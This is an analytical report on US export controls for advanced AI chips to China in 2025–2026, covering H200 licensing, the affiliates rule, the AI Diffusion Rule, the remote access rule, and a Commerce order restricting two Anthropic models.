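The supply condition protects American customers, which was not a purpose of the earlier chip rules. An exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any US order for its advanced chips. The sales also may not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Taken literally, this is hard to satisfy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by Asianet Newsable, notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both the H200 and Blackwell chips on the same 4-nanometre process. If Nvidia could have sold more Blackwells in the US, almost any H200 made for China would have used capacity that could have made them.

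The customer checks are closest to the purpose BIS stated in 2022. The exporter must confirm that no military, intelligence or weapons user will receive the chips or access them remotely. It must also describe how the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and list any remote users in China, Macau, Russia and five other countries. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's permission to give undisclosed users models trained on the chips.

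Tang and Tran doubt that American officials can verify much of this inside China. Buyers can move chips after import, and shell companies can hide who uses them. In 2022, BIS cited military-civil fusion as its reason for restricting every Chinese buyer. Either written assurances are weak protection now, or the 2022 restriction covered far more buyers than it needed to.

### The laboratory and the tariff

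Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must test a sample of the chips. The lab must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. Independent testing makes sense as a security measure because a manufacturer might understate what its chip can do.

The security reason for requiring the tests to take place in the United States is less clear. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to cross the Pacific twice to reach a Chinese buyer, and they incur a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the tariff isn't in the BIS rule and that the government imposed it separately, at the same performance thresholds. Tang and Tran write that BIS required the detour so that the United States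 could collect the tariff.

The treatment of direct shipments supports their reading. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that exports to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial. Yet an H200 sent straight from Taiwan poses the same risks as one that has passed through an American lab. Defenders could reply that US officials can check a shipment most reliably on US soil. But routing the chips through the US also avoids a legal problem. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which left the 15 per cent share of H20 revenue open to challenge, whereas a duty on imports is routine.

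### The purpose behind the new wording

BIS still cited national security, saying the conditions were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Almost any US lead would satisfy that wording, but not Sullivan's 2022 formula. BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in most other countries, so it would consider an application to export an H200 to Alibaba in Hangzhou but would normally refuse one for an Alibaba data centre in Malaysia.

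The loosening was an open policy change, because Trump announced it and BIS published the new review policy. The revenue aim is closer to drift. Trump spoke publicly of taxpayers, but BIS explained the laboratory requirement only as a way to verify performance, so someone reading only the rule would not learn that the location of the test raised revenue.

BIS issued this as a final rule without first taking public comments. It set no expiry date or review clause, and did not say what would lead it to restore the presumption of denial or remove the licence requirement. Trump came closer to naming an end point in November 2026. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he suggested in a Fox News interview that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. His remark was an aside and binds nobody, but a policy like that would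 resemble the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected.

### Cap, slow or shape

Tang and Tran ask whether the United States is trying to cap Chinese capability, slow its progress or only shape the conditions in which it develops. The January rule can't achieve all three. A cap would require a fixed limit, and BIS had just raised the limit from the H20 to the H200, which has 6.7 times the TPP. To slow China down, the United States would need to keep a steady gap between the chips it uses and the chips it sells. Shaping China's development would mean getting its developers to build on American chips, which higher sales would help.

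Officials leaned towards shaping. In the press release announcing the rule, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" and that controls should change with technology "while protecting national security" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

The best argument for the sales is that software ties customers to hardware. A Chinese laboratory that writes its programs for Nvidia chips has less reason to struggle with Huawei's, which leaves Huawei with fewer customers to learn from. Sales also help fund Nvidia's next generation of chips, while American companies keep the best chips. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

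Critics answer that the H200 is too powerful to sell to China for an uncertain benefit. According to the Institute for Progress, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips from the H200's generation. Tang and Tran conclude that the sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term without changing Beijing's plan to replace American chips.

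*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, makes a different criticism. It faults both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating chips as a prize to withhold or trade, when developers such as DeepSeek can make up for weaker hardware with more efficient methods. It also argues that allies such as Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands cannot plan around a policy that keeps changing. The first point applies to strict controls as much as to selling the H200. The second applies more specifically to 2025 and 2026, when a chip could go from banned indefinitely to licensed within a few months.

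Much of this dispute is about whether American sellers can create dependence if the Chinese government is determined to prevent it. By January 2026 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, as Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* on the day BIS issued the rule.

### What China bought

The United States approved far more chips than China let in. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved 879,000. These figures became public only on 19 November 2026, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved total, which includes AMD chips, was already close to the estimated allowance of 1 million H200s.

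BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have links to the Chinese military. Together they account for 31 per cent of the total, a share that Chris McGuire, a former US official, called "astonishing". He questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. The department replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements, as Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports. Both statements can be true, because the rule bars military users as BIS's own regulations define them, and a place on the Pentagon's list does not by itself disqualify a buyer.

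No H200s had been delivered to China by May 2026, and Kessler told Congress on 14 July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take their first H200s under its own case-by-case import licences, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

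Beijing limited purchases in several ways. Tang and Tran describe reports that it approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio. According to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a November 2026 Reuters story carried by CNA, Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese processors for running them. This split suited China because it could use American chips for training, which was the hardest task and the one that most worried BIS, while saving much of the remaining market for its own manufacturers.

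The same story reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Nvidia's accounts suggest a smaller trade. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. The prices in the CNA story imply that a server with eight H200s had cost about $300,000 a year earlier, or $37,500 per chip, and

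$2.4 billion ÷ $37,500 = 64,000 chips

A server contains more than its AI chips, so the real number may be somewhat higher, but it is very unlikely to be 600,000. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sales, or the estimate is too high. If customs valued the chips at their sale price, the 25 per cent tariff on that quarter's sales would have raised about $600 million.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments and that its sales forecast included none. She gave no reason. Huang had resigned five days earlier after reports of affairs, including one with a businesswoman whom US authorities have linked to Chinese intelligence. He returned on 23 November, after Trump had lobbied for him. By then the Commerce Department had imposed new chip controls and Senate Democrats were promising an investigation,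 according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount*.

These results don't fully support either side of the argument. The United States offered the H200, but Beijing kept most of its companies from relying on it, which weakens the argument that sales would keep China dependent on American chips. The large transfer of computing power that critics feared had also not happened by November 2026, mainly because China refused it. Chinese companies kept buying weaker American products, however. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion, more than 14 times Nvidia's licensed sales in the October quarter.

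### The affiliates rule and the trade truce

On 30 September 2025 BIS published the "affiliates rule". Until then, an organisation on the Entity List could often buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The new rule automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties, directly or through other firms. Listed parties' stakes are added together, so stakes of 30 and 20 per cent would be enough, in an example from National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). BIS said it wanted to stop restricted parties from operating through "legally distinct" affiliates, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). On its face this was adaptation, because the rule closed a well-known way round the list.

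The rule was in force for about six weeks. On 30 October, Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea. The United States promised to suspend the affiliates rule, and China promised to suspend new export restrictions on rare earths, metals needed for electronics and weapons. BIS suspended the rule for one year from 10 November 2025. Unless BIS acted again, the rule would return on 10 November 2026.

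Bessent announced on 24 September 2026 that the United States and China had extended their truce to 10 January 2027, and on 9 November BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the same date. BIS gave no substantive reason beyond the need to continue the pause (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026). It also put off considering the public comments on the rule, and it neither repealed nor revised the text (Dechert, *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026).

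### Controls as bargaining chips

The suspension of the affiliates rule had an expiry date, after which the restriction would return. In practice, the suspension depended on the truce, which gave the rule something like a lifting condition. It stays suspended while China keeps exporting rare earths, regardless of whether listed companies buy through subsidiaries. A listed firm could cut every tie with the Chinese armed forces without making repeal more likely, and it could keep buying through an affiliate for as long as the truce held.

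The trade may still have been worth making. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and its restrictions on critical minerals helped force Washington to back down in 2025, according to *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. American weapons makers need these minerals, so a government could reasonably accept a gap in its export controls to secure them. That is a national security decision, but it differs from the one BIS explained when it issued the rule.

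The risk is that both governments learn to use controls as leverage. China won relief by restricting something the United States needed, not by changing how its companies used American technology. The United States learned that a new control can be useful in negotiations, which gives officials a reason to adopt controls they may be willing to give up. There is no good evidence that BIS wrote the affiliates rule for that purpose. But once the rule was part of the truce, BIS could no longer decide whether to drop or enforce it based on need without affecting the trade talks.

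The H200 was less clearly part of a bargain. Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea* reported at the time that the Busan meeting left China's access to Nvidia chips unresolved. Trump approved the sales more than five weeks later, and Reuters describes the change only as following the trade negotiations. China never fully took up the offer, so if the H200 was a concession, Beijing valued it less than Washington had expected.

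Trade diplomacy also affected the timing of new controls. Trump had reportedly put off tougher chip limits, and on 16 November 2026, two days before he flew to Shenzhen to meet Xi, he told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there" (Head Topics, *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). The Commerce Department nevertheless announced its remote access rule the same day. China's commerce ministry said the new restrictions violated the two leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures. Eight days later it extended its own suspension of restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony to 10 January 2027, the day the American suspension also ends.

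## The AI Diffusion Rule and the remote access rule: from chips sent to China to computing rented anywhere

The remote access rule of November 2026 replaced the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before it left office. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it did not repeal the rule for another 18 months. Both rules responded to Chinese companies getting American computing power outside China. The Diffusion Rule would have rationed chips to most of the world, while its replacement mainly restricts who can rent them.

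### Quotas for most of the world

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced chips "to any end user in any destination". BIS gave three main reasons. Chips sent to any country, even an ally with strong export controls, might be stolen or diverted. Trusted buyers abroad needed large numbers of chips if the world was to share the benefits of AI. And American developers might have to build data centres overseas to keep their lead.

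Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes how BIS sorted countries into three groups:

| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 countries and territories, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan | Unlimited chips, except for companies from the embargoed group |
| Embargoed | 23 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, plus Macau | Presumption of denial, wherever their companies operate |
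| All others | Most of the world, including 17 of the 27 EU members | Licence needed, with exceptions and a quota for each country |

The default quota for a country in the last group was an aggregate TPP of 790 million. Since an H100 scores about 15,800,

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

A government could double its country's quota by making security commitments to the United States. Small orders needed no licence under a low-volume exception. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), this exception let one buyer receive chips with a combined TPP of 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Large data-centre companies could apply for a general authorisation to build around the world, but they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and close partner countries.

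BIS changed the policy openly, announcing a worldwide framework and explaining at length why it wanted one. It is less clear that the quotas served the stated purpose. A quota limits how many chips can be diverted from a country, but it treats careful and careless importers alike until their government makes a deal with Washington. Ned Finkle, an Nvidia vice president, called the rules "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure" and said they would do nothing for American security, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Nvidia stood to lose sales, but BIS had also acknowledged that the risk of diversion varied by destination and buyer.

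### A control on models themselves

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run the model without paying to train it. BIS wanted companies to store the weights of the most advanced American models abroad only under strict security.

The Diffusion Rule therefore added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that the entry covered only "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would have presumed denial everywhere except the 18 allied countries. The control also covered models that companies trained abroad on controlled American hardware.

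For a sense of scale, a single H100 working at its full 16-bit speed would need

10^26 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.01 × 10^11 seconds

or about 3,200 years. A cluster of 16,000 H100s would need about 73 days, and longer in practice, because real clusters never reach full speed.

The control on weights followed from BIS's purpose more directly than the quotas did, since a rival who steals the weights gets the finished model without needing the chips to train it. But the government dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so BIS never enforced the control. BIS deleted the entry in November 2026. By then the Commerce Department had used a letter to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

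### Why the government dropped the rule

The Commerce Department said the Diffusion Rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. Foreign governments and chipmakers had also complained. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes Microsoft president Brad Smith telling the Senate that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they couldn't necessarily count on the United States for AI. The European Commission objected to the "second-tier status" of many countries and said EU members should be able to buy American chips without limits.

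These objections concerned the burdens the rule imposed. Nobody in the administration argued that the risk of diversion had gone away, and Kessler promised a replacement that would keep the technology from adversaries. He told enforcement staff to ignore the rule until BIS could formally rescind it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

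The replacement took a long time. In February 2026 BIS sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) notes that this rule continued the Diffusion Rule's own rulemaking, and that BIS had earlier said it intended to rescind only "portions" of the Diffusion Rule. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that in March the Commerce Department confirmed it was discussing new export rules but denied that it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

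The March proposal also had tiers, based on the size of the order. Orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 processors would get quick approval. At a TPP of about 54,000 each, 1,000 processors total about 54 million, twice the limit of the Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception. Buyers placing larger orders would need permission before applying for a licence, and might have to accept inspections. An operator planning a cluster of 200,000 or more processors in one country would have to invest in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have to give Washington security assurances.

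The administration withdrew the plan just over a week later. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to opposition from the American AI industry.

### Access in return for investment

The US government kept the investment condition when it licensed chips for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It required the UAE to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own infrastructure. Tom's Hardware points out that the Diffusion Rule had never required such investment.

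In July 2026 BIS let the UAE government and certain companies receive advanced chips without a licence. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) lists several reasons, including the UAE's defence partnership with the United States and its commitment to prevent diversion. BIS added that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments.

Only the commitment on diversion bears directly on whether chips will reach China. The investment promise might still strengthen the American AI industry, which BIS also counts as a security interest. Because BIS announced the investment terms openly, they are better evidence of a change in policy than of drift. But they changed what a friendly government had to offer, since under the Diffusion Rule it could get a larger quota through security commitments alone.

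### The cost of leaving the rule on the books

The government's decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also cast doubt on an older control that officials wanted to keep. Since November 2023 exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or parent in China, even if the company operated elsewhere. In January 2025 BIS moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the section of its regulations that contained the new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, so exporters could reasonably ask whether the one for Chinese subsidiaries still applied.

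BIS answered a year later. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, said that the older requirement still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule. A BIS spokesperson told Tolomia (2026) that the agency was only clarifying requirements that had been in place since 2023.

By then the chips may already have been exported. In Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), an unnamed industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands had been exported during the year. This is one person's estimate, so the real number could be much smaller. Chris McGuire, the former official who later criticised the H200 approvals, said Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips abroad, "very likely at scale".

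BIS had some grounds for saying the law was clear. Mondaq had reported in May 2025 that BIS had announced no change to the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies worldwide. But BIS also let legitimate data-centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice", which suggests it knew that some buyers and sellers had read the law differently in good faith. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created.

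Other exporters faced a milder version of the same problem. A company that sent a large order to Poland without a licence complied with the government's announcement but not with its regulations, and officials could change the announcement much faster than the regulations. Foreign governments also faced uncertainty. The ranking that had offended them stayed in the regulations until November 2026, and they could not know whether the next version would require quotas, inspections or investment.

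### How the remote access rule works

BIS released the new interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

BIS calls the controlled products "super intelligence (SI) chips", which most people would call AI chips. The phrase does not refer to how capable an AI system is. Under a definition in the rule, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), even a program that recommends products to online shoppers counts as an "SI tool".

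National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could apparently still rent time on them in one of those countries.

The main control now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the exporter knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

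Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- **Linked data centres.** Sites that share resources and workloads as "a unified whole" count together, even if they share only a digital connection.
- **Indirect customers.** The control also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to one.
- **Later changes.** If a data centre starts serving restricted companies after the chips arrive, it needs permission even though the chips have not moved.
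- **Customer checks.** Exporters must find out how a data centre screens its own customers. If it can't or won't say, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation.

The clause on indirect customers may have the widest effect. If a European AI company rents a cluster in Norway and sells a model to a firm in Shanghai, the Norwegian data centre could fall under the rule. Holland & Knight base this reading on the explanation BIS published with the rule.

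BIS exempts computing that data centres provide only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software don't qualify, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption could help Chinese social media and shopping companies. In principle it keeps the control closer to its purpose, since a shopping recommender poses little military risk. But a data centre can quickly switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model.

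Data centres that already supplied "significant" computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained what happens to a data centre that applies but receives no answer in time. Comments on the rule close only four weeks before the deadline, so BIS would have little time to correct any mistake before operators must comply.

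### What 12 million TPP means

The threshold is small by the standards of AI data centres:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

On National Law Review's figures, 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or four full racks, are enough to exceed the limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the count as the access that restricted "companies" receive at a data centre. The plural suggests that several small Chinese customers could exceed the limit together.

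WilmerHale calls the new threshold notably low and compares it with the Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception of 26.9 million. The new threshold, 12 million, is about 45 per cent of that, but the two measure different things. The exception limited how many chips an ordinary foreign buyer could receive in a year without a licence, while the new threshold limits only the computing that a data centre rents to restricted companies. A data centre in Thailand with only Thai customers could therefore exceed 12 million many times over without triggering this control.

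The number is also far below what a company would need to train a frontier model. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP equals 750,000 trillion operations per second. To reach the 10^26 operations in the Diffusion Rule's control on weights, a cluster of that size would need

10^26 ÷ (7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 1.33 × 10^8 seconds

which is more than four years at full theoretical speed. If BIS wanted to stop only the largest training runs, it could have set the limit much higher. A low limit makes more sense if officials also worry about Chinese companies running finished models or adapting existing ones, or about weapons designers, who may need much less computing.

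As chips get faster, the limit will cover smaller clusters. If TPP scores keep doubling at the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues found, and BIS doesn't change the limit, about 50 of the best chips will exceed it within three years, compared with 223 today. The rule would then cover fairly ordinary business computing.

The threshold is also low compared with the direct sales to China that the government has allowed. BIS had approved the sale of 150,000 H200-class chips to Tencent, which together have nearly 200 times the computing power that now triggers a licence for a rental abroad. The rules differ less than this comparison suggests, because both transactions need a licence and BIS reviews both case by case.

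The new control doesn't cover chips rented in American data centres, which, as National Law Review points out, have never been exported. If the danger is that a Chinese developer gains computing power, it is much the same wherever the chips are. Enforcement does depend on location, since American officials can inspect a data centre in Virginia far more easily than one in Johor. The gap also reflects the limits of export law, which gives BIS a stronger claim to control goods that have left the country.

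### Five new countries, the UAE and chip designers

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". In licensing decisions, it will weigh the effects on US security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work, and how far its government cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026).

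Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if their suppliers report shipments to BIS every month. That gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in all five countries. A plausible security reason for the exemption is that BIS can more easily hold an American company to account. The exemption does not cover the data-centre control, which also applies to American-owned sites abroad.

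In July, BIS had removed the UAE from one of the country groups to which the chip controls apply, so the new rule had to name it separately. Lawyers describe the UAE's position differently. Holland & Knight lists it as a new licence requirement, while Legal 500 says the rule preserves the favourable treatment the UAE received in July. Most shipments need a licence, with a presumption of approval, but shipments solely for companies that BIS has already approved need none.

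A third part of the rule deals with Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. Factories now need a licence to ship certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorised. Holland & Knight warn that this affects Israeli companies immediately, because designers based there cannot qualify as authorised and must already have BIS's approval. BIS may have wanted to prevent Chinese designers from hiding behind foreign companies, but the measure also disrupts Israeli chip designers and has little to do with stopping Chinese companies from renting GPUs in Malaysia.

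BIS also kept part of the Diffusion Rule as it repealed the rest. It removed the country groups, the quotas, the low-volume exception and the control on model weights. But A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that it retained the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which the Diffusion Rule had expanded. The administration kept this wider jurisdiction even though it had called the Diffusion Rule overreaching.

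### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale quotes its advice that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Lawyers widely relied on that advice in cloud computing matters.

BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The House has passed the bill, but it has not become law. Critics can fairly ask why BIS supported the bill if it already had that power. In August 2026 a lawyer at Baker McKenzie said it was "widely acknowledged" that the Commerce Department could not enforce a rule on remote access, according to Tom's Hardware.

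The drafters partly avoided the problem by attaching the control to the chips. An exporter needs a licence because it is shipping hardware for a forbidden use, and BIS has long restricted exports based on how the buyer will use the goods. This reasoning works well for new shipments. It is more strained for chips already abroad, where BIS treats a change of customers as a "transfer (in-country)" although the chips stay in the same rack. It is weaker still for the 90-day deadline, because, as WilmerHale notes, BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the required licences would lift.

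The 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now also says that these words always covered a data centre that rented more than half of its total computing power to such a company, and it advises anyone who broke that rule to report themselves. National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban existed for three years without anyone noticing.

BIS's earlier statements count against its new interpretation. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to data centres that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag that the chips might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. It would have been simpler to say that a data centre mainly serving Chinese companies already needed a licence. The warning does not strictly contradict the new interpretation, because it concerned different prohibitions. But CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework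 and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* listed renting data centres abroad among the loopholes previously open to Chinese companies. Anyone penalised for rentals before November 2026 would have a good argument that they had no fair warning.

### The split in Washington and the reply from Beijing

The rule went out in Kessler's name, but BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its drafting. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called this distancing unprecedented and said it might point to a breakdown in how agencies coordinate export controls, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips*.

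Three days before the announcement, Bessent had publicly criticised the Commerce Department over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American officials suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Bessent said the Treasury and several other departments had wanted restrictions on Megaspeed for months, but that "Commerce has the pen". Megaspeed had said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit exports.

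Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to Global News. If so, diplomatic concerns delayed a measure whose stated purpose was to stop diversion. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Justice later took the lead.

This disagreement matters because BIS has to decide licence applications under a rule that it says other agencies wrote. Legal 500 notes that BIS hasn't set out what it will consider for data centres. The Treasury might want BIS to refuse most applications, while Commerce might prefer to approve them. Bessent said on 20 November that the existing limits on older Nvidia chips for China were sufficient and that "the remote access has been curtailed", as WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)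 reports.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised to protect Chinese interests. Its complaint about jurisdiction has some substance, since the rule can require a Malaysian company to ask the US government before it takes on a Chinese customer in Malaysia. Malaysia was more cautious, and its trade ministry had said days earlier that the country welcomed data centres but would not let others use it to evade export controls. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce may respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations when countries tolerate evasion.

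### A logical extension of existing controls?

According to The Vanguard USA, BIS's rule calls the data-centre control "a logical extension of existing controls". That is mostly right about the control's purpose. A Chinese weapons laboratory can run the same simulation on a rented chip as on one it owns, so it could easily get round a ban that covers only sales. Closing that gap is adaptation, much like the 2023 changes that dealt with foreign subsidiaries.

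The events behind the rule make its purpose less certain. According to Tom's Hardware, one reported motive was Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A White House official alleged that Moonshot had trained it using Nvidia servers in Thailand and outputs from American models. Because Moonshot is a commercial developer, concern about its progress fits Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead better than the military purpose BIS stated in 2022, although under military-civil fusion officials could argue that the two aims are hard to separate.

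The phrase understates the rule's legal reach. Earlier chip rules depended mainly on where a chip was going and who would receive it. This one also depends on who uses the chip years later, who owns those users, and whom they supply with models. The change is large enough that BIS had backed a bill in Congress to authorise something similar.

The rule is also in tension with the policy behind the H200 sales. In January 2026 officials wanted Chinese developers to keep building on American technology. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Johor is doing that, and the owner of the data centre can cut off its access at any time, which nobody can do with a chip in Shenzhen. The threshold counts total processing performance (TPP) whatever the chip's age, so it restricts rentals of H200s as well as rentals of the newer chips that officials could cite in the rule's defence.

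### Getting off the list

The Commerce secretary can add countries to the five that now need licences, after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The detailed summaries by National Law Review, A&O Shearman and Legal 500 mention no procedure for removing a country, and no expiry date, review clause or event that would end the data-centre control. BIS can revise the rule in response to comments but is not required to.

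BIS has not said what level of enforcement would persuade it to drop the licence requirement for Malaysia as a whole. The closest it has come is listing the factors it will weigh in individual licence applications for the five countries. If Malaysia tightened its export controls and cooperated fully with American investigators, its importers might get licences more easily.

The data-centre control applies to Macau and to countries in Country Group D:5. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that the State Department identifies those countries through its arms embargoes. If the United States ended its arms embargo on China, Chinese companies could in principle be freed from the control without BIS deciding anything about AI. While the embargo remains, they would face the control even if China proved that its armed forces never used rented American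 chips.

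## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's Claude models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted the use of two of Anthropic's Claude models over the internet. This control was further removed from hardware than the remote access rule BIS issued five months later, which covers foreign companies that rent American chips. When the department imposed the order, it named no conditions for ending it. It lifted the order after 18 days, once Anthropic had made commitments that also covered future models.

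### Anthropic's own limit on Mythos

Anthropic had restricted its technology before the government did. In April 2026 it shared Claude Mythos Preview with only a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that the model was too good at finding security flaws to distribute more widely (Fortune, 2026). These partners belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using such models to defend software.

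If the danger was the model's hacking ability, Anthropic could sell the model widely once it could keep ordinary users from reaching that ability. On 9 June it released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look harmful. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the staff working on safeguards in the month before launch and deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

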